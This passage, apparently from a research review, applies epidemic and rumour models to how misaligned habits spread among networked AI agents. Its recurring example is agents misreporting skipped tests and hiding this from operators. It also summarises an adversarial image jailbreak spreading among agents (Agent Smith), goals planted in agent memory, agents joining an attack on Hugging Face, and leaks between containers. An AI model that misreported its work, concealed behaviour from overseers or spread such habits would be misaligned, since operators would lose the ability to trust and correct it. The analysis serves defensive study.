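A group of 30 can also behave differently from a group of 10,000. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Agents remember their recent games. To simulate large populations, the researchers recorded a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and drew each agent's choices from those probabilities.

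Groups sometimes settled on the word that individual agents liked less. A lone Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. The outcome also depended less on chance in larger populations. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" agreed on "African" in 63% of runs in a small population and in all runs in a large one. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A behaviour that takes hold in half of all tests with 30 agents could therefore be almost certain to take hold among 10,000, or almost certain to fail.

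In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded choices to find out how many stubborn agents can overturn an established word. In populations of 10,000 on a network with hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the stubborn agents occupied the hubs, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest links. Conventions varied widely around these medians, with some collapsing without any stubborn agents and a few surviving until every agent was stubborn. The paper cites 25% from experiments with people, and 2% to 67% for earlier AI populations without a network.

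In a naming game, agents gain directly from agreeing with each other. The results therefore apply better to conventions, such as a shared format for test reports, than to false reports that an agent has other reasons to avoid.

### Thresholds in people and AI agents

When people and AI agents share a network, the spread of a behaviour depends on the thresholds of both. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) repeated two human experiments with five language models. The original participants had chosen between energy policies or between messaging apps, knowing each option's features and the percentage of their peers who already supported or used it. Each model played these participants one at a time, using details such as their age, education and income. From the choices, the researchers estimated what share of a participant's peers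 would have to adopt an option before the participant did.

All five models had lower thresholds than people in both experiments. In the energy experiment, the peer percentage had a weight of 13% in people's choices, 51% in GPT-3.5's and about 30% in Claude Haiku 4.5's. Its weight in GPT-5 mini's choices was only 12%, but that model still had lower thresholds than people. In simulations on real social networks, replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied support for the policies by 1.14 and adoption of the apps by 2.22.

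A contagion is simple if the threshold is low enough for one adopting contact to be sufficient. An agent with five contacts and a threshold of 15% adopts after one of them does, because one in five is 20%. The simulations can't show how often this happens among deployed agents, because they assume that every agent follows a threshold and that an AI agent's support counts as much as a person's. The models were also imitating people in a survey, and may respond differently to those they work with.

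### When one message is enough

Other experiments suggest that a single peer can be very persuasive. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models judged the same text, for instance whether a remark was sarcastic. When the two disagreed, one model read the other's answer and explanation and judged again. The researchers scored the shift towards the other model's answer from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Most scores were above 0.5, and those of Gemma 3 27B averaged between 0.78 and 0.89 across the three tasks. In the sarcasm task, Gemma shifted more than any other model, although it had started out confident, giving the same answer in all ten repeats for 99.95% of the texts. In 7–15% of cases, depending on the task, the model instead became surer of its original answer.

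In the Mind Viruses study, about half of the agents that met a single carrier likewise became carriers, although an automated search had selected the messages for their ability to spread.

The results probably conflict partly because the agents received different information. Laustsen and colleagues gave agents an explanation, whereas the only social evidence in the threshold experiments was a count of peers. A good argument may influence an agent as much as several endorsements. None of these experiments tested this directly by varying the argument and the number of peers together.

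The invented peers also raise a problem for relying on thresholds as protection. One sentence claiming that seven peers agreed moved the model as far as seven endorsements would. A single carrier might therefore get past a threshold by writing that most of the team already skips the tests, though such a claim might work less well coming from a colleague than it did coming from the researchers' prompt. Someone who controls several accounts could also make one source look like many.

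One source is plausibly enough for an agent to adopt a behaviour it can use or check by itself, such as a shortcut, a working exploit or an answer stored on a wiki. One source is also plausibly enough for instructions that the software loads automatically. Agents are more likely to need several sources before they adopt a shared convention, believe a claim that seems implausible, take an action that looks forbidden or join a scheme that fails unless most agents cooperate. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is consistent with either pattern, because hundreds of agents joined after one had found a way in and a second had confirmed it.

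The habit of misreporting tests could also need either one exposure or several. An agent that sees it as a way to save time can adopt it on one colleague's advice, but an agent that sees it as cheating may wait until it seems normal. In the second case, a safety test with one carrier would show no spread, so an operator would need to repeat the test with several carriers in the same team.

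## Recovery, relapse and immunity

In the worked example, an agent that stops misreporting tests never starts again, because operators add a warning to its instructions. Most other ways of losing a behaviour do not prevent it from returning.

| What happens | What it removes | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The software wipes the context | The habit, unless the agent saved it | Susceptible |
| Someone overwrites the memory file | The saved copy | Susceptible once the context has gone too |
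| The agent corrects itself | The habit, at least for that session | Perhaps resistant until the context goes |
| Operators shut the agent down | The carrier | Gone, but its replacement is susceptible |
| The developer retrains the model or rolls it back | A disposition in the weights of every copy | Depends on the new weights |
| Operators add a warning | The habit, if the warning works | Immune while the warning stays in place |

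The rate of self-correction is especially hard to measure. The benchmark from Wu and colleagues can't provide it, because an agent that did no harm may have run out of time rather than corrected itself. Estimating the rate would require experiments on a whole cluster of agents.

### Recovery that does not last

Suppose the operators only wipe the context of each carrier they notice. Every recovered agent is then susceptible again at once, so S = 1 − I, and the SIS model applies:

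dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

The share of carriers stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. Apart from I = 0, this happens when β(1 − I) = γ, or

I = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0.

With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 a day, the share of agents with the habit settles at 50%, or 5,000 of the 10,000. Each day 1,000 carriers lose the habit and 1,000 other agents pick it up, so an average agent spends five days with it, then five without, and catches it about 36 times a year.

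The SIRS model covers the cases in between, where immunity lasts for a while. A warning might disappear when the software summarises a long context, for example. If recovered agents lose their immunity at a rate ω, then

dS/dt = −βSI + ωR

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI − ωR

In a steady state with some carriers, the second equation gives S = γ/β = 1/R0, and the third gives R = γI/ω. Since the three shares add up to 1,

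I = (1 − 1/R0) × ω/(ω + γ).

If immunity fades at a rate of 0.05 a day, it lasts 20 days on average, and in the long run 10% of agents are carriers, 40% are immune and 50% are susceptible. The number of carriers peaks at about 1,840 around day 47, dips to just under 900 a month later, and then settles at 1,000.

| Average length of immunity | Long-run carriers among 10,000 agents |
|---|---|
| None (SIS) | 5,000 |
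| 5 days | 2,500 |
| 20 days | 1,000 |
| 100 days | 238 |
| Permanent (SIR) | 0 |

R0 is 2 in every row, and early growth is the same because hardly any agents have recovered yet. The equations in *Epidemic processes in complex networks* show this for the SIS and SIR models. On day 20 there are about 50 carriers in each case, and an operator who looked only at the first 20 days couldn't tell whether the habit would die out or persist. In a finite population, chance eventually ends even an SIS epidemic, but with 10,000 agents and an R0 of 2, that would take far longer than any company could run the agents.

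Replacing agents can lower R0 yet keep the habit from dying out. If recovery is permanent but operators replace 5% of all agents each day with new ones that lack the warning, carriers leave sooner and R0 falls to 0.4/(0.2 + 0.05) = 1.6. But the new agents are susceptible, so the habit persists and settles at 7.5% of agents. Operators would have to replace 20% of the agents a day to bring R0 down to 1.

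### A million simulated agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied an SIS equation to populations of up to a million agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads both images and text and is now several generations old. Each agent kept an album of the last ten images it had received. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The researchers planted an image that agents nearly always picked from their albums and that made them produce a harmful sentence the researchers had chosen.

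Let c be the share of agents carrying the image. Only the agent asking the question can pass it on. A given pair has a carrier asking and a non-carrier answering with probability c(1 − c), and β is now the chance that the image then takes hold. There is one pair for every two agents, so the share of new carriers per round is βc(1 − c)/2. With a chance γ of recovery per round,

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

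This is the SIS model with R0 = β/(2γ). The share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β if β is greater than 2γ, and otherwise falls to zero.

In the largest simulation, almost every agent had produced the harmful sentence after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's title refers to a single image, but the researchers put copies of it in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. Starting from one carrier would typically have added about 17 rounds. A carrier can spread the image only when it is the one that asks, which happens half the time, so the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average. The researchers' estimate that a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds more than a million is slightly too low, because their differential equation lets new carriers start spreading the image partway through a round.

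Both constants were very favourable to the spread. β was close to 1 because the image worked on the model directly, without relying on an argument that the agent might reject. A written message designed to spread in the same way infected no agents. Recovery was slow because nobody looked for the image, and it left an album only when ten newer images had pushed it out. An agent received an image in about half of all rounds, so this took about 20 rounds. A carrier asked about ten questions in that time, so R0 was close to 10. Random pairing also gave every carrier a constant supply of new partners, which agents in fixed teams would not have.

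Shortening the album to two images should cut R0 to about 2, and the equation then predicts that the share of agents carrying the image settles at 50%. After 16 rounds, between 44% and 56% of agents were producing the sentence, depending on the version of the image, compared with 78–90% for an album of ten. But the share kept rising and passed 90% around round 23, probably because carriers kept receiving the image from other carriers, and each new copy restarted the wait for it to drop out of the album. The SIS model assumes that exposing a carrier again has no effect, but here it delays recovery, so the recovery rate γ falls as the image becomes common.

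Gu and colleagues conclude from the equation that any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ makes the image die out. With β near 1, carriers would have to lose the image within two rounds on average. Gu and colleagues leave open how to achieve this in practice.

### Relapse from saved memory

Wiping a context doesn't cure an agent that reads the same instructions from a file when it restarts. Suppose sessions end at the rate γ, a new one begins immediately, and with probability f the agent takes the habit back from its memory file. Carriers then recover at a rate of only γ(1 − f), and

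R0 = β/(γ(1 − f)).

If half the carriers relapse in this way (f = 0.5), R0 doubles from 2 to 4 and the long-run share in the SIS model rises from 50% to 75%. A habit that would otherwise die out with an R0 of 0.8 would instead persist with an R0 of 1.6. Some of the goals that Das and colleagues planted in memory survived 100 sessions, so f could be high for agents that save what they are told.

A habit may also return from stored work that contains no instructions. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an agent on DeepSeek V4-Chat write four answers to each of a set of questions, and a scorer that favoured long answers chose which one to store. A second agent, which had no scorer, looked up these stored answers while it worked on new questions. Liu measured how much its answers differed from those of an agent that used an unbiased store, on a scale where zero means no difference. The difference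 was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). It fell by 84%, to 2.03, when a language model merged and summarised the stored answers before the second agent used them.

Newer models did not show the effect. The distance was 0.00 for DeepSeek V4-Pro in three runs and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one. A preference for citing authorities also didn't carry over in any of 15 controlled runs, although an earlier run, which Liu could not replicate, had given a distance of 11.45. The tests used only six new questions, and a distance of exactly zero might mean that the newer models ignored the stored answers. Ignoring stored answers would not protect them from a file that the software loads automatically. Liu also reports finding no safe level of contamination, but the lowest level tested was 20% biased memories. Those results come from settings in which the effect appeared.

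The study doesn't show that deception returns in the same way as length, which is a harmless trait. It suggests that after curing an agent, operators could start a fresh one on the same store and check whether the habit comes back.

### When contact makes carriers stop

In the models so far, carriers recover at a rate that doesn't depend on the agents around them. In the rumour models that Daley and Kendall introduced in the 1960s, people stop spreading a rumour because of whom they meet. "Ignorants" haven't heard the rumour, "spreaders" tell it, and "stiflers" know it but no longer tell it. A spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour loses interest and becomes a stifler, so when two spreaders meet, both stop. In Maki and Thompson's simplified version from 1973, only the spreader who started the conversation stops. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (Rada,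 Coletti and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two versions lead to the same equations for large populations.

Let S and I be the shares of ignorants and spreaders. A spreader converts ignorants at a rate βS and meets people who already know the rumour at a rate β(1 − S), so

dI/dt = βSI − β(1 − S)I = β(2S − 1)I.

At the start S is close to 1, and the number of spreaders grows at the rate β. This rate is positive however small β is, so the model has no epidemic threshold. Early spreaders rarely meet anyone who could discourage them, because almost nobody else has heard the rumour.

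Dividing by dS/dt = −βSI and integrating gives

I = 2(1 − S) + ln S.

The number of spreaders peaks when S = 1/2, at 30.7% of the population. It returns to zero when S = 0.203, so 20.3% never hear the rumour. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (2020) credits Sudbury with proving this limit for the Maki–Thompson model. This share doesn't depend on β, so a rumour that spreads slowly eventually reaches as many people as one that spreads quickly.

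In the SIR model with R0 = 2, the habit also fails to reach 20.3% of agents, because the final-size relation is the same equation, ln S = −2(1 − S). A log of which agents had ever recommended skipping tests therefore wouldn't be enough to tell whether they stopped because operators cured them or because their colleagues already knew. A count of active carriers would be, because it peaks at 3,069 agents in the rumour model and 1,534 in the SIR model. The difference matters because stiflers stop recommending the habit but may still have it. If they all keep it, nearly 8,000 agents will still be misreporting tests after the spread is over.

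Real carriers may stop for both kinds of reason. Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, combined them by letting spreaders also forget the rumour spontaneously. If γ is the rate of forgetting and σ the rate at which a spreader would stop if everyone it met already knew the rumour, the final size is

z = 1 − exp(−εz), with ε = (β + σ)/(γ + σ).

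This equation has a solution above zero only if β is greater than γ, which is the same threshold as in the SIR model. The value of σ does not affect the threshold, but it strongly affects the final size. Adding σ = 0.4 to the worked example leaves R0 at 2 and reduces the final size from 79.7% to about 45%.

A rumour that seems to be fading may be about to return, so an operator who mistakes a lull for recovery could stop monitoring too early. *The Maki-Thompson model with random awareness* (Coletti, Luiz and Rada, 2025) gives an example in which about 5% of people never pass the rumour on and most of the others do so only after hearing it four times. The rumour dies down after a first wave, but by then many people have heard it two or three times, and a larger second wave follows without any outside cause.

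Contact can also prevent recovery. In simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas, agents kept a belief because all their peers still shared it.

Rumour models don't include agents that argue back. Suppose a share v of the agents resist the habit and also talk carriers out of it, and let κ be the rate at which a carrier would give in if every agent it met did this. Then

dI/dt = βSI − γI − κvI.

At the start S = 1 − v, and the habit can't take off if

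v ≥ (β − γ)/(β + κ).

To prevent an outbreak, passive resistance (κ = 0) has to cover 50% of agents, as before. If resistant agents are as persuasive as carriers (κ = 0.4), 25% is enough, so in a population of 10,000, 2,500 agents that argue against the habit are as effective as 5,000 that only ignore it. Allowing agents that have changed their minds to relapse doesn't alter the threshold, because there are too few of them at the start to matter. In the Mind Viruses study, one resistant agent did warn the agent it met. If only recovered agents argue back, though, they can shorten an outbreak but not prevent it, because none exist when it begins.

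### Warnings that work imperfectly

A warning that fails on some agents has to go to more of them. If it works on a fraction e, the share to warn is

v = (1 − 1/R0)/e.

A warning that works on too few agents can't prevent an outbreak, even if every agent has it. With an R0 of 2, the warning has to work on at least half of the agents. With an R0 of 5, it has to work on at least 80%.

| Warning works on | Share to warn, R0 = 2 | Share to warn, R0 = 5 |
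|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 56% | 89% |
| 80% | 63% | 100% |
| 60% | 83% | not enough |
| 40% | not enough | not enough |

An imperfect warning may also make every agent somewhat less likely to adopt the habit at each exposure, rather than protecting some agents completely and others not at all. Suppose all 10,000 agents receive a warning with e = 0.4. The reproduction number is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 under either kind of warning. If the warning protects 4,000 agents completely, 31.4% of the other 6,000 adopt the habit, or about 1,880. If it lowers each agent's adoption probability from 0.2 to 0.12, all 10,000 remain susceptible and 31.4% of them adopt the habit, or about 3,140.

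Exposing each agent once can't distinguish a warning that protects 40% of agents completely from one that lowers every agent's risk by 40%, because adoption falls by 40% either way. Ten exposures per agent would reveal the difference. With complete protection, the protected 40% would still be unaffected after the tenth exposure, along with a few others that escaped by chance. With partial protection, 72% of agents would have adopted the habit by then, compared with 89% of agents that had no warning. The warning in the Mind Viruses study had an e close to 1, though subtler messages might lower it.

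### Spread before detection

Operators can only quarantine carriers they know about. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, studied this problem after the SARS outbreak of 2003. They defined θ as the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or from people who never have any. If isolation prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would happen after symptoms, the reproduction number becomes

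R = R0 × (1 − ε(1 − θ)).

With perfect isolation, ε = 1 and R = θR0, so an outbreak is controllable only if θ is less than 1/R0. This means each person must infect fewer than one other, on average, before showing symptoms. Any delay between symptoms and isolation has the same effect as a larger θ.

| Disease | R0 | Spread before symptoms | Perfect isolation works if this is below |
|---|---|---|---|
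| SARS (Hong Kong) | 2–4 | under 11% | 25–50% |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | up to 20% | 10–25% |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | 5% at the highest R0 |

Fraser and colleagues concluded that SARS and smallpox are easier to control by isolation and contact tracing than influenza or HIV. A difference in spread before symptoms may explain why SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19, according to *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*.

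In the worked example, operators cure each carrier as soon as they notice it. Both of its conversions therefore happen before detection, so only earlier detection would help, not stricter quarantine afterwards. A carrier converts 0.4 agents a day, so to limit it to one conversion, operators need to find it within 2.5 days on average, instead of five.

Operators can also use message logs to find carriers sooner. Suppose that whenever they catch a carrier, they immediately check every agent it has messaged. They can then find a recruit either through its own behaviour or through its recruiter's, each at a rate of 0.2 a day. On average, a recruit stays active for 2.5 days and converts one other agent, which puts the habit exactly at the threshold. Even perfect tracing is barely enough, and it would miss agents that picked up the habit from a shared message board.

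Deceptive carriers make the spread harder to control because they can hide the symptoms. If agents conceal their skipped tests well enough to double the average time to detection, R0 rises from 2 to 4, the final size from 80% to 98% and the critical immune share from 50% to 75%. If instead one carrier in ten goes unnoticed for 50 days on average and the rest for five, R0 is 3.8, and that tenth accounts for more than half of all conversions. Both results assume that concealment doesn't interfere with recruiting. An agent that also hides from its colleagues would expose fewer of them. If it took twice as long to find but sent half as many messages, R0 would stay at 2 and the spread would be slower.

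Some carriers may have no harmful behaviour to hide. In a few of the failed Agent Smith runs, the image kept spreading between albums, but the agents carrying it stopped producing the harmful sentence. An operator who searched only for the sentence would have missed these carriers, although any of them could still pass the image on.

Successful isolation can make hidden spread look worse than it is. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* found that hospitals became better at isolating patients with symptoms early in the pandemic, which probably raised the share of infections that came from people with few symptoms. For example, if hidden carriers cause 30% of transmission without isolation (θ = 30%), R0 is 2 and isolation is 90% effective, R falls to 0.74, but hidden carriers cause 81% of the remaining cases. An investigator should therefore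 estimate θ using data from the start of an outbreak, before isolation has removed most of the visible transmission.

Quarantine must also cut every route out. Wu and colleagues used the default settings of a tool for running coding agents to start two containers, which are meant to keep programs separate. One container could read a file that the other served over their shared network, until the researchers turned off the receiving container's network access. An operator who isolated a carrier in such a container without changing the settings might leave ε well below 1.

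### Truth-tellers and investigators

If carriers conceal what they do, a company might add agents that always tell the truth or agents that check what others say. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) compares the two in a simulation of 900 agents. Each agent deceives, tells the truth, or investigates. Investigators are also honest, but verifying what others say lowers their score. Agents tend to copy neighbours with higher scores.

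The scores work like rock, paper, scissors. With the main settings, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 over an investigator because it doesn't lose points for checking. The population therefore tends to cycle. Deceivers multiply among truth-tellers, investigators multiply among deceivers, and once deception is rare, truth-tellers replace the investigators.

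Song and colleagues then fixed some agents permanently as truth-tellers or investigators. The table shows the strongest effect on the remaining agents and, in brackets, the share of fixed agents that produced it.

| Network | Most deception with fixed truth-tellers | Most truth-telling with fixed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 85.1% (13%) | 66.0% (29%) |
| Network with hubs | 88.8% (2%) | 74.1% (1%) |
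| Every agent linked to every other | 70.0% (30%) | 80.0% (20%) |

Fixed truth-tellers increased deception because they gave deceivers a permanent supply of victims. Fixed investigators kept deception unprofitable, which allowed the other agents to be honest without having to check. Adding fixed agents beyond the shares in the table weakened both effects. The shares for the network with hubs may be very low partly because the scoring adds up an agent's results over all its links, so hubs can gain or lose much more.

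The paper also reports that a penalty for exposed deceivers did not stop the cycles. This is weak evidence about the effect of punishment, because at the settings used the penalty formula reduces a deceiver's loss instead of increasing it. A deceiver that meets an investigator loses 0.15 with no penalty and only 0.03 when the penalty parameter is 0.8. The results in the table are unaffected, since those simulations set the parameter to zero.

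The simulation included no language models, and its investigators never made mistakes, but the contrast with the SIR model is still useful. In the SIR model, an honest agent that ignores a carrier protects others because the carrier has wasted a message. In the simulation, an honest agent that a deceiver can exploit makes deception more rewarding, so other agents copy the deceiver. Before relying on honest agents to contain a deceptive habit, an operator would need to know whether carriers gain anything from dealing with them.

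## Testing the model against data

Suppose the operator in the worked example has spent 30 days counting the agents that misreport tests, and the number has doubled every 3.5 days. An SIR model with R0 = 2 fits those counts almost perfectly, but so do other models that predict very different outcomes.

| Explanation | Carriers on day 20 | Carriers on day 30 | Long-run carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
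| SIR, R0 = 2 | about 50 | about 350 | 0, after 7,968 agents have had the habit |
| SIS, R0 = 2 | about 50 | about 370 | 5,000 |
| No recovery, β = 0.2 a day | about 50 | about 390 | 10,000 |

A gradual rollout of a faulty model version could also produce this curve, so a good fit to one rising curve is weak evidence for any of these explanations. Better evidence for one of them would be a correct prediction that the others don't make, such as how the curve falls or what happens when the operator cuts the number of messages. Simulations with SIR built in, such as the one in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, can't provide this evidence.

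### Alarm in a simulated crowd

A better test is to use language models to generate agents' reactions and then see which equations fit. *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) did this with 24 agents leaving a virtual building for an assembly area outside. About every three seconds, the software gave each agent a description of how its neighbours looked and sounded, and the language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, updated the agent's mood and behaviour. An agent counted as alarmed if its mood was unpleasant and agitated. One agent started in a panic, and no rule copied emotions between agents.

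The alarmed share, averaged over 20 runs, rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, fell as the crowd reached the assembly area, and settled at 22%. The table shows the root-mean-square error of each fit.

| Model | Error in the alarmed share | Equivalent number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| SIR | 0.128 | about 3 of 24 |
| SIS | 0.076 | about 2 of 24 |
| SIS with a threshold term | 0.076 | about 2 of 24 |

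SIR did worst because the alarm never disappeared. The fitted curve was kept from falling to zero by a recovery rate of just 0.02, which raised R0 to 5.0, a value that Durupinar calls uninterpretable. SIS allows a lasting level of alarm, and agents that had calmed down could indeed become alarmed again.

But SIS doesn't match the whole curve either. In that model, the rate of change depends only on the current share of carriers, so the share can climb to its long-run level but never overshoot it. No single pair of β and γ can make the share reach 47% and then settle at 22%, because reaching 47% requires an R0 of at least 1.89, while a long-run level of 22% requires an R0 of 1/(1 − 0.22), or 1.28.

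The threshold model replaces βI(1 − I) with βI^h(1 − I). An h above 1 would suggest a critical mass, but the best-fitting value was close to 1, so these runs show no sign of a critical mass.

An SIRS model can overshoot and then settle, but Durupinar did not fit one. A simpler explanation for this pattern is that the agents calmed down because they had reached safety, which would change β or γ partway through. The late level of alarm also ranged from 0 to 76% between runs, which the average does not show.

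None of these fits shows that agents caught alarm from one another, because an evacuation is alarming in itself. In similar evacuation runs, agents with alarmed neighbours tended to be in a worse mood at the next step. That association disappeared once Durupinar controlled for differences between runs and for changes over time within each run.

The best evidence of contagion comes from another scenario, in which 26 agents stood in a long lane with four panicked agents at one end. The other agents were alarmed 60% of the time when they could perceive one another's expressions and 9% of the time when they couldn't. Durupinar used the same 20 crowds in both conditions, so about 51 of the 60 percentage points depended on what agents perceived, and the remaining 9 correspond to spontaneous onset. This control establishes contagion in the lane but doesn't measure how much of the alarm in the building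 was contagious.

The result also depends on the language model. When Durupinar ran the lane simulation with GPT-4o mini, the four agents meant to panic showed hardly any alarm. No other agent became alarmed in any of the 20 runs, but it is unknown whether they would have if the four had panicked as intended.

### News on a network of agents

Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, studied 128 agents running on GPT-3.5, each with five neighbours and one of 32 personality profiles. One agent shared a report of a protest or an attack in the Philippines. At each step, the software asked every agent that had not shared the report whether it would share it, once for each neighbour that had already done so. Agents that shared the report remained sharers permanently, which ruled out recovery, so the results can't show whether a model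 with recovery would work better.

The researchers compared two descriptions of the spread. In an agent-based model, they estimated each profile's chance of sharing from individual decisions and then simulated the network. They also averaged over the network to get equations for a reluctant group and a willing group. If U₁ and U₂ are the shares of agents in each group that have not yet shared the report, E is the share that have, and k = 5 is the number of neighbours, then

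dU₁/dt = −kτ₁U₁E

dU₂/dt = −kτ₂U₂E.

The averaged equations, with only two parameters, had an error of 0.0223, compared with 0.0414 for the agent-based model, which has 33. But Tian and colleagues chose τ₁ and τ₂ to minimise this error, whereas the agent-based model was used to predict the curve from individual decisions, which is harder. When they limited the agent-based model to the same two groups, its error rose to 0.139, so two groups are enough to reproduce the curve but too few to predict it from what the agents do.

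The fitted rates also differ from the measured behaviour. In a separate test, agents in the willing group agreed to share a report 82% of the time. A chance of 82% per step corresponds to a rate of −ln(0.18), or about 1.7, but the fitted τ₂ was 0.285. One likely reason is that the averaged equations assume sharers are spread randomly across the network, whereas on the real network sharers cluster together and soon run out of neighbours to convert. A low fitted rate can compensate for that error, but the same rate could be wrong for a network with different links.

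### Agents that act alike without contagion

In these experiments, the researchers knew which agents were in contact and which started the spread. Logs from deployed agents are harder to interpret because shared weights or inputs can make agents act alike, as the impossible tasks may have done in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Suppose agents work in pairs, and half the pairs have a prompt stressing tight deadlines. Of the agents with this prompt, 40% misreport test results, compared with 2% of the others. No agent influences another. Even so, 38% of agents whose partner misreports results also do so, compared with 16% of agents whose partner doesn't. The difference comes from partners having the same prompt, but it could be mistaken for contagion. It disappears when an investigator compares only agents with the same prompt.

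If nobody recorded the prompts, the logs alone couldn't show whether one AI system picked up a behaviour from another or both showed it for some other reason, such as similar prompts. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, they may have become friends because both enjoy thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing.

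Their proof covers the case in which an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected to whom and how they behave. A friend's past behaviour is a clue to the friend's trait and, because friends tend to be alike, to one's own. It therefore predicts one's next action with or without any influence, so knowing who acted first doesn't reveal whether there was any.

Shalizi and Thomas also examined Christakis and Fowler's argument about obesity in the Framingham records. The argument was that if person A names B as a friend but B doesn't name A, influence should run mainly from B to A, so an asymmetry in the data would point to real influence. Shalizi and Thomas showed that the same asymmetry can appear in a simulated network with no influence.

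Conversely, contagion can be mistaken for a disposition in the weights. If agents mostly exchange messages with others on the same model, a habit that starts by chance in one of them may spread within that group.

Researchers can measure contagion from observations if they record every trait that affects the behaviour, or every trait that affects who is connected to whom. This is rarely feasible with people, but it is much easier for an operator of AI agents, which has records of each agent's weights, prompt and task. The operator can also assign agents to teams at random, so that traits don't affect the connections. Events that affect a whole team would still need separate checks.

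### Similar agents on Chirper.ai

Hashemi and Macy (2026) had none of these controls in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*. They analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network similar to X whose users are all language-model agents. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts were similar to their own when they connected. The similarity between connected agents then rose sixfold over a year.

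Such a large increase suggests that the agents influenced one another. It also appeared among 4,805 agents that had no initial description of their character, so similar descriptions can't be the whole explanation. But Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive rather than causal. Agents could unfollow one another, so the connections that lasted a year may have been between agents that were becoming more alike anyway.

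Changes to the models behind the agents could also have made the agents more alike. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Chirper.ai ran its agents on a shared pool of model variants. Replacing a variant could change the style of many agents at once. Hashemi and Macy found that software became better at recognising the posts as AI-written over time, and suggest that agents had reinforced one another's style. A change of models could produce the same trend. Comparing connected agents with pairs that never connected, over the same months, would help distinguish the two explanations, since a change across the whole platform should make both kinds of pair more alike.

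### People behind the agents on Moltbook

On Moltbook, people can be the common cause, because an owner can tell an agent what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to detect this, since agents are scheduled to wake every four hours or more to check the site. Li divided the standard deviation of the time between an agent's posts by the average time between them. A value below 0.5 suggested that the agent was following its schedule, and a value above 1 suggested that a person was prompting it.

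Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including a mock religion and declarations of hostility to humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that posted irregularly, one followed a suggestion from the platform, and one had mixed origins.

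Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand, which provided a check on this method. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention. But the shutdown itself could have made their timing look irregular. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 would score 1.4 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation left out the long gap. Timing was also unrelated to promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts. The percentages are therefore rough, and Price and colleagues conclude that public records alone can't show how much people prompted the agents.

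Similar doubts apply to evidence of contagion in replies. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts, and interpreted this as contagion. The same pattern could arise if each agent were reacting to a divisive subject rather than to the tone of the post.

In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) shuffled which replies were paired with which posts or comments. In the real data, 29.7% of replies to negative messages were negative, compared with 19.7% after shuffling. The general mood of the site can't explain that difference, but a subject shared by the message and its reply could.

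There was also little sign of slower spread. The average mood of Moltbook posts correlated with that of comments at 0.550 on the same day and 0.540 on the next. However, most posts stop attracting comments within hours, so a daily test could miss faster spread. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise reports that agents on Moltbook interact heavily without lasting influence on one another.

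### Two simple contagions can look like a complex one

Even when a behaviour does spread by contagion, it may not be possible to tell from a curve how the contagion works. *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement* (Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young, 2019) considers two simple contagions that help each other spread. An observer who tracks only one of them will see what looks like a complex contagion.

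Suppose a carrier of the test-skipping habit normally converts 0.1 agents a day, but seven times as many if it also has a second habit, such as praising colleagues who finish early. If x is the share of carriers with both habits, the average number of conversions per carrier per day is

0.1(1 − x) + 0.7x = 0.1 + 0.6x.

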